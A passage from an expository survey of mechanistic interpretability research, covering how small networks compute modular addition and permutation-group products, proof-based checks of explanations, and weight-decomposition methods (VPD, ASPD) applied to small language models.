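Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. The algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention grew, and the change came at a larger share in wider networks. But these comparisons cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were about a third of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

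### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the split. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group's ReLUs as a single shape. The input to a typical neuron is

$$\cos(A + \phi_1) + \cos(B + \phi_2),$$

where the phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are fixed for that neuron. If the two phases are equal, the expression depends only on the sum of the two points, so the whole group's inputs form a flat disc, as the pizza requires. If the phases are unrelated, the group needs all four coordinates, and its inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut).

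Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found the disc there too, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave almost the same distribution of phases. The torus appeared in a different design, which places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Since the disc is a flattened torus, they argue that all these networks use one family of shapes, and that the clock as first described doesn't occur in practice.

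This is strong evidence about what reaches the neurons. It is consistent with the earlier finding that their activations contain the cosine of the sum, because that was measured after the ReLU. But the networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues rated their networks from 0 to 1 on how little the right answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one seems to depend partly on how much detail an "algorithm" should include.

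McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, deliberately include less. They base their account on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 leaves both remainders. A neuron can pick out the numbers that share a remainder if its frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 66, for example, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6.

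The modulus 59 is prime, so no such exact lists exist. Each neuron instead responds to numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, a set the researchers call an approximate coset. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score well above the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number that trained networks used grew in the same way. Modulo 66, networks also preferred frequencies that give exact lists. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. They can't explain why a one-layer network without learned embeddings uses every frequency, while adding embeddings or another layer cuts the number to a few.

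Sines may not be the best units for every network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of ReLU networks are close to square waves, which jump between two values. A sine of the same frequency captures 81% of a square wave's variance, and the Fourier basis needs a series of further frequencies to capture the rest. Each neuron's output phase still equaled the sum of its two input phases, as expected. This was largely true even of networks trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. Models that combined those networks' phases with clean waves supplied by the researchers reached 95.8%, so part of that accuracy reflects the researchers' own knowledge of the algorithm.

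### Shuffling cards instead of adding numbers

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of actions with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One action does nothing, and every action can be undone by an action in the set. When three or more actions are combined in a given order, it doesn't matter which adjacent pair is combined first.

Shuffles of a row of cards also form a group. Swapping the first two cards of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the other order gives ACB and then CAB, so unlike in addition, the order matters. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form the group $S_5$. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing them in sequence.

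*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock to such groups. A representation gives every action $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying the matrices for two actions gives the matrix for their combination, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, the matrices rotate a plane, with one representation for each frequency. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has a one-dimensional irreducible representation called "sign", which is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. It also has a four-dimensional one called "standard". This comes from the five-dimensional representation that moves the entries of a list, after setting aside the list's total, which no shuffle changes.

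In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which means $c = ab$. For a rotation, the trace is twice the cosine in the clock's score. For the standard representation, it is the number of cards that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer wrong by one swap scores 2.

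Their main network fitted this well. The traces of just the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Its embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly the number these two representations take up. The researchers could recover the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons almost perfectly, and removing the matrix for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained with other random seeds often learned other representations, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the algorithm is general but the choice of representations varies between networks.

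The researchers could explain how the ReLUs multiply two matrices only in the one-dimensional case. In the neurons for the standard representation, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for just 11% of the variance, and $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately accounted for most of the rest.

### The same neurons read as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They interpreted the neurons using subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the card in slot 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle gives a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card from slot 5 to slot 1.

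Consider a neuron that checks whether the combined shuffle belongs to this last coset. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in slot 5 to slot $j$, and the second moves whatever is in slot $k$ to slot 1. The combined shuffle takes the card from slot 5 to slot 1 only if $j = k$. The neuron adds one number for $j$ and one for $k$:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for $j$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
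| Number added for $k$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when $j = k$. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed must detect them. If either neuron is active, the card did not go from slot 5 to slot 1. With such neurons for all 25 pairs of slots, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on shuffles of six cards, the inputs to over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied there. Removing the remaining neurons changed the accuracy of only two of the 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value reduced the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to less than $10^{-12}$. The coset account predicts that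 this change should help, because each neuron can then also compute what its partner computes, but the matrix account does not predict the improvement.

Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues point out that counting the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share gives scores that track the trace. For the cosets in this example, the count is exactly the standard trace plus one, because it is the number of cards that the two shuffles send to the same slot. Output scores therefore can't show which account is right.

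### Turning explanations into proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found gaps in the coset account as well. Many different choices of numbers would cancel when $j = k$, and the account doesn't identify which of them work. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified, and it can't explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since a function constant on cosets usually mixes several.

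Their own account combines the two. The standard representation of $S_5$ has a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card, and its matrices only shuffle these vectors. (With three cards, the vectors would point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.) The researchers call this set a $\rho$-set. Each neuron has a starting vector $b$ from the set for one input and $b'$ for the other. The two shuffles move these vectors, and the neuron compares the results along a fixed direction $a$. The neuron is constant on cosets because $b$ can move to only five places, and it belongs to one representation because a matrix from that representation moves $b$. This can produce the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset neuron.

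Adding up the neurons for all 25 pairs gives the score of answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top(b - b')\big).$$

If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is −1/4, and that of a vector with itself is 1. When $z$ is right, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ does nothing, so $\rho$ leaves $b'$ alone. The ReLU removes the terms with $b = b'$, and every remaining dot product is −1/4, the lowest possible. For a wrong $z$, some pairs of different vectors come to coincide, and their dot product of 1 lowers the score. (This assumes that the five vectors differ along $a$.)

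This account also explains an older puzzle about why networks learn the second four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much less often than the standard one. The second representation's smallest $\rho$-set has ten vectors instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program takes a trained network and an explanation and builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates a minimum for the ideal network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. It also calculates the most that the real network's deviations from the ideal could reduce that margin. If the minimum margin is larger than the maximum reduction, the real network must be right on that input.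 The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which a bad explanation can lower but not make false.

The score in the formula depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the program can check the ideal network on a single input. The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
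| $\rho$-sets | 50.4% |
| $\rho$-sets, in the 55% of networks without a known departure | 91.7% |

The $\rho$-set proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the failures occurred because the direction $a$ differed between neurons or some of the 25 pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

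The zero for cosets doesn't show that the coset account is false. The program uses the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also built the proofs for both their own account and the coset account. Their second result is harder to dismiss. When they repeated the coset interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests supports the account less than it first seemed to.

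Proofs of this kind may be difficult to extend to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as small, unstructured errors that add up as the program bounds each step.

### Why training finds these units

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports Fourier features in recurrent networks too, so they don't depend on one architecture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains these features with a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which frequencies compete during training and the random starting weights give some an advantage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this theory can't show why training would arrive at the Fourier basis, because it already describes the weights in that basis. The paper tries instead to derive the basis from statistics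 of the training data. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the same question for the irreducible representations of any finite group.

In practice, researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only by examining it after training. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that this matters because two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on the algorithm each has learned.

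## Splitting the weights of a small language model into components

A language model has far too many weights to read one by one, as researchers can with a small arithmetic network. A single weight also rarely means anything by itself, because it helps process many unrelated inputs. Parameter decomposition tries to address this by writing the weights as a sum of simpler components, each of which matters for only some inputs.

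A network's weights and nonlinearities carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Unlike replacing a layer with a transcoder, splitting the weights into components preserves the network's architecture, because any subset of the components adds up to weights that the same architecture can run. The method also works the same way for attention layers and MLPs.

### Four requirements

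The matrix below is the sum of two rank-one matrices. In each, the row gives the direction it reads and the column gives the direction it writes.

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). For (1, 1), the first piece reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes (2, 2), while the second reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. For (1, −1), the first piece writes nothing and the second writes (4, −4). The output for each input depends on all four weights in the original matrix, but only one of the two pieces contributes to it.

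Splitting the matrix into its two columns also gives two rank-one pieces, but then each input requires both pieces. The first split is better only because of the inputs the network receives; the weights alone give no reason to choose either one.

Bushnaq and colleagues look for pieces, called parameter components, that meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
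- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network would count as a single component and there would be nothing left to do.

### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept the top $k$, and trained those to reproduce the output without the rest. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that every component took up as much memory as the whole network, that researchers had to choose $k$ in advance, and that the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings. They add that gradients often poorly predict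 the effect of removing a component.

Their stochastic method splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. A full parameter component may consist of several subcomponents, possibly from different matrices, and researchers have to group them afterwards.

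Instead of using gradients, the method trains a second network to predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input. A value of 1 means that the network needs all of the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. To test these predictions, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g_c = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The network with the masked weights $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$ must still give nearly the original output. A penalty on the importance values prevents the second network from marking everything as important.

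In the example above, the input (1, 1) can have an importance of 1 for the first piece and 0 for the second. The output is then (2, 2) whatever the second mask is.

### The lookup table

Removing all the unimportant components at once and checking the output is not enough to test a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that would pass this test perfectly without explaining anything. Each training input has its own component, chosen so that a network with only that component gives the right output. The component has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. One extra component, unimportant on every input, makes the components sum to the network's weights.

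A network with a single weight can show this. Suppose it multiplies its input by 3, and the training inputs are 1 and 2. The lookup table has a component of 3 for the first input, another component of 3 for the second, and an extra component of −3. They add up to 3, as required. For each input, keeping only the important component gives the correct output: 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Yet anyone could build this table from the outputs without looking inside the network.

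The table fails if removing any combination of unimportant components must leave the output unchanged. For the input 1, the second and third components are both unimportant, so removing only the −3 should keep the output at 3. Instead, the remaining weight is 3 + 3 = 6, and the output is 6. A single component of 3, important on both inputs, passes the test.

This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In the lookup table, however, the two sets together give a weight of 6, which is wrong for both inputs.

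### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks don't reliably find such failures. Suppose a network has 100 unimportant subcomponents, and 50 of them raise an output by 0.1 each while the other 50 lower it by 0.1 each. Under random masks these effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that lower the output gives an error of 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that masks chosen this way could make decompositions trained only on random masks do worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the masks that change the output most and trains the subcomponents so that these masks change it less.

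The search can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise, and an unrestricted search could choose masks that make this noise add up on any single input. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that the search has to find faults that recur. Training uses a version that takes less compute and carries the masks over from one batch to the next.

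The full training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | Changes in the output under the worst masks found |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}$ | Changes in the output under random masks |
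| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ | High causal importance |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ | Any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights |

The decomposition keeps the difference in the last row, $\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, as an extra piece, so the pieces always add up to exactly $W$. Its importance is defined as zero, so the masks can remove it like any other unimportant piece.

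Bushnaq and colleagues include the frequency loss because a rank-one matrix can still serve two unrelated functions. They saw signs of this in some subcomponents, whose function depended on whether the activation pointed along the read direction or against it. If a subcomponent is fully important at $s$ positions in a batch, its frequency loss is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. This expression is about 4,484 for one subcomponent with $s = 500$ and totals about 3,986 for two with $s = 250$ each, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the frequency loss. The importance loss is the same in both cases. They chose this formula largely by trial and error and don't claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

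### A model with 67 million parameters

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents but left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 at each position in a text.

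The subcomponents come from the model's own weights, but a second network selects the ones that matter on a given input by predicting their causal importance. This network is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048, while the model it helps to explain has four layers and a width of 768. It reads activations from every layer of that model and from later positions in the text.

The researchers measured how much of the model's ability each masking rule preserves by comparing the masked model's loss with the original model's loss at different points in training. A score of 27%, for example, means that the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did 27% of the way through training.

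| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do better than removing every unimportant subcomponent, probably because the masks keep about half of each one on average. The subcomponents marked as unimportant therefore still contribute something.

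The results are much worse when the search for bad masks runs for longer. The KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so removing certain combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

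Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, though they don't think complete robustness is necessary or even desirable. They suggest asking whether it withstands the removals researchers are likely to make in practice. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network depends on the same robustness, and they don't know how much is enough.

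### Comparison with transcoders

Splitting a mechanism into many narrow subcomponents shouldn't work in VPD, for the same reason the lookup table fails, because the outputs of the extra copies add up to too much when the masks bring them back. To test this, the researchers trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. All four used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, counting only those active at least once in a million tokens. (The figure of 10,000 above comes from a different threshold.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all their latents.

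They also compared the directions that the units write. In the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents resembled more than one latent in the larger one, which suggests feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD decomposition resembled more than one subcomponent in the largest.

Although the number of subcomponents is stable, VPD doesn't find the same ones each time. Between runs that differed only in random seed, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. The average was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders, both trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the components of any one decomposition describe the network well but aren't the only way to divide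 it.

For a given number of active units, VPD reconstructed the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way. But those transcoders learn to match each layer's output, whereas VPD learns to match the final predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders to match the predictions as well, VPD's advantage disappeared.

The transcoders then had a different weakness. The researchers trained one group on the original activations and another on activations that included the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. A third group learned to replace one layer at a time. They tested every group under more than one of these conditions and measured how much the model's loss rose:

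| Method | Tested as trained | Tested under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for the particular errors present during training, instead of imitating each MLP. VPD is less accurate than the best transcoders, but its accuracy is about the same in every condition. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation, although training with many different masks also prepared it for changes in condition.

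The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents. The researchers tested this by giving a language model five passages, four of which activated the same unit, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD did well only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### One behaviour, several attention heads

Each layer of the model has six attention heads. In layer 1 (counting from 0), one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers usually call this a previous-token head and treat it as a unit. But several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and researchers who analyze the layer head by head have to describe each of them separately.

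VPD splits the query and key matrices for all six heads together. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one, so it is also a sum over pairs of subcomponents. For head $h$, current activation $x$ and earlier activation $x'$, a pair consisting of query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ adds

$$(v_c \cdot x)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R\,u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x').$$

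The vectors $u_c^h$ and $u_{c'}^h$ are the parts of the two write directions that belong to head $h$, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The middle factor can therefore be large for nearby tokens and small for distant ones, and it can differ between heads.

One pair of query and key subcomponents accounts for the attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, so the pair acts as a nearly constant preference for the tokens just before the current one. The effect is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention.

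The heads appear to read from largely separate parts of the residual stream and so to copy different information, which could let the layer carry forward more about the previous token than one head can. The evidence for this separation is weak, since the overlaps were close to those of random matrices.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. That pair draws attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again in several heads. Dividing the layer by heads therefore splits each behaviour across several heads and puts different behaviours together in one head.

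VPD can easily find behaviours spread over several heads because none of its losses rewards keeping a subcomponent within one head. As Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, a subcomponent having weights in many heads is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is spread over them. The removal experiment is better evidence. VPD can also find more local behaviour. One query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" lies mostly in a single head, where it attends to an earlier "it" or "there", and sometimes to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

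### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. The simpler search only required that the chosen subcomponents predict "her" when the others were switched off, and it kept six. The stricter search also required the prediction to hold when random and adversarial masks were applied to the others, and it kept 150.

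| Subcomponents kept | Others off | Others random | Worst masks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are easy to understand. Four carry the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word, and two make a pronoun more likely after the verb "lost". With only these six, the model predicts "her" more confidently than it normally does, because the components that favour other words are missing. The full model includes those components, so an explanation based on the six alone leaves out much of the computation.

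The researchers also found six subcomponents that predict "his" after "The prince lost". When they ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model still predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the model's default and "her" needs a specific signal.

A prompt with an open angle bracket shows more directly that the simple test can class subcomponents as unnecessary when the full model needs them. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a few subcomponents of the layer 1 attention output from the full model cuts this to 0.015, but removing them from the pruned circuit, with everything outside it switched off, leaves the probability close to 1.

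### Changing an emoticon

If a subcomponent has a clear job, it should be possible to change that job by editing its weights. The researchers chose a subcomponent in the layer 2 MLP that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. To make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, they replaced the direction this subcomponent writes with one that points away from the letter "o". The subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, which reverses the direction and so promotes "o".

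They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank change to the weights. For each method, they weighed the probability of "o" after an emoticon's first character against unwanted changes to the model's other predictions. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused less disruption near emoticons, but the manual edit caused less across text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures.

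Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The test also favours the edit, because they measured success only where the edited subcomponent was active. At least five others respond to the first characters of emoticons, and the test doesn't show whether the edit changed the emoticons that only those subcomponents detect. Still, the edit needed no training, and its purpose is visible in the weights. That could be useful when examples are scarce.

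### Where the pieces meet

Subcomponents add up neatly only until they reach a nonlinearity. Suppose one contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2. With a ReLU, the neuron's output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Separately, the two would give 3 and 0, so a description of what each does alone doesn't predict what they do together. (This model uses a smoother function than the ReLU, but the problem is the same.)

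Bushnaq and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often subcomponents that feed an MLP affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs hardly interacted, while a few subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others. Interactions were especially common in layer 1, where the researchers suspect the decomposition is partly faulty. They expect unrelated circuits not to interfere with each other, which would keep the problem manageable. But they haven't yet explained how the subcomponents interact at the neurons, so their account of the model's computation is incomplete.

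It is also unclear how well VPD works on larger models. A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and VPD's several loss weights and learning rates need retuning for each new model.

### Tying weights to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai try to decompose larger models by using activations again. They argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in too many ways, and that the model's activations can help to choose among them. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each weight component with a latent, and the component is on when its latent is active.

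The latents have two tasks. Together they must reconstruct the residual stream, as in an SAE. The components that they switch on must also reproduce the output of the weight matrix:

$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training therefore takes place at the matrix itself, and the error doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. But the components no longer have to add up to $W$, and removing the inactive ones no longer has to work in every combination.

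Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models. They compared it with VPD and with a transcoder-like version that uses the same direction both to activate a component and to read its input. These are the scores on an odd-one-out test, where guessing gives 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder-like version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
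| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's components were nearly unreadable in the two larger models. Ignoring importance values below 0.1 raised its score to 0.53 in GPT-2, but only to 0.22 in Gemma and 0.26 in Qwen. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, with the same loss weights for all three models. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically didn't help, but better tuning still might, so the results show only that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models.

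They also subtracted selected components from the real weights and measured the effect on the latents of a separately trained SAE. In Qwen, removing the ASPD components linked to one latent concentrated the change on that latent 6.7 times as much as removing random components did. The figure for VPD was 0.9. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change was in the chosen latent. This SAE-based test probably also favours ASPD, because ASPD trains its own latents in much the same way.

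In a larger experiment, Cao and colleagues split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the known circuit that chooses between Mary and John. They found components for names, for repeated names and for words that follow a name. Removing one pair of query and key components from a head in layer 8 greatly weakened the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Some components were coarser than the circuit requires, such as one for "a word after a name" where the researchers expected "the word after John". The researchers knew what to look for, so the experiment doesn't test whether ASPD can discover a new circuit.

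ASPD lacks the protection against lookup tables, but its components are easier to interpret in larger models. Cao and colleagues accept that requiring components to be removable in any combination guards against feature splitting and may make them easier to edit. When they added a version of this requirement to the transcoder-like method, its odd-one-out score in GPT-2 fell from 0.54 to 0.18, about the same as guessing. They leave combining the requirement with ASPD to future work.

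## What the cases have in common and how to test a choice of units

In each of the seven cases, a rival description exposed something that an earlier set of units had hidden. Here is one example from each:

| Network or task | Earlier unit | What it presupposes | What it revealed | What it hid | Rival that exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Directions for black, white and empty | The network tracks colour | Nonlinear probes can recover the board | A simple linear code | Labels for mine, yours and empty |
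| Language model activations | SAE latents | Features are rare and add together | Many readable features, without labels | How much the latents depend on the SAE | SAEs with other sizes, encoders and seeds |
| Line lengths | One direction for the count | The count varies along a straight line | The approximate count | The rotation that compares the count with the line width | Curves |
| Subject–verb agreement | SAE latents | Neurons are too mixed to give small circuits | Small circuits with readable parts | Equally small circuits in the network's own neurons | Hidden MLP neurons |
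| Choosing between Mary and John | A direction in an MLP | A direction that changes the answer carries the variable | A way to shift the answer | A pathway that is normally idle | The whole MLP |
| Combining shuffles | Matrices | The network multiplies matrices | Which representations it learns | How the ReLUs combine two shuffles | Cosets, then $\rho$-sets |
| A four-layer language model | Attention heads | Each head is a working unit | Which head attends most to the previous token | A preference that several heads share | Subcomponents of the weights |

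The earlier descriptions were rarely false. A single direction does predict the character count well, and the matrices do show which representations a network has learned. But good scores didn't show what the descriptions left out. For example, a probe that explains 98.5% of the variance doesn't reveal the twisting curve. The alternatives aren't final either. The coset account revealed a gap in the matrix account but has gaps too, and the subcomponents that cut across attention heads change from one training run to the next.

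### Colour and shape in two neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why a good score can't settle the choice. Let colour $c$ be 1 for blue and −1 for red, and let shape $s$ be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The network has two hidden neurons and no nonlinearity:

$$h = \left(\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

One dictionary has four entries that point both ways along the two neuron axes, and each entry stands for a whole object, such as a blue square. Another has entries for blue, red, square and circle, which lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Both rebuild every activation exactly, but they use different numbers of entries:

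| Input | $h$ | Active entries, neuron axes | Active entries, colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1.41, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle | (−1.41, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 2 |
| Red square | (0, −1.41) | 1 | 2 |
| Blue with no shape | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1 |

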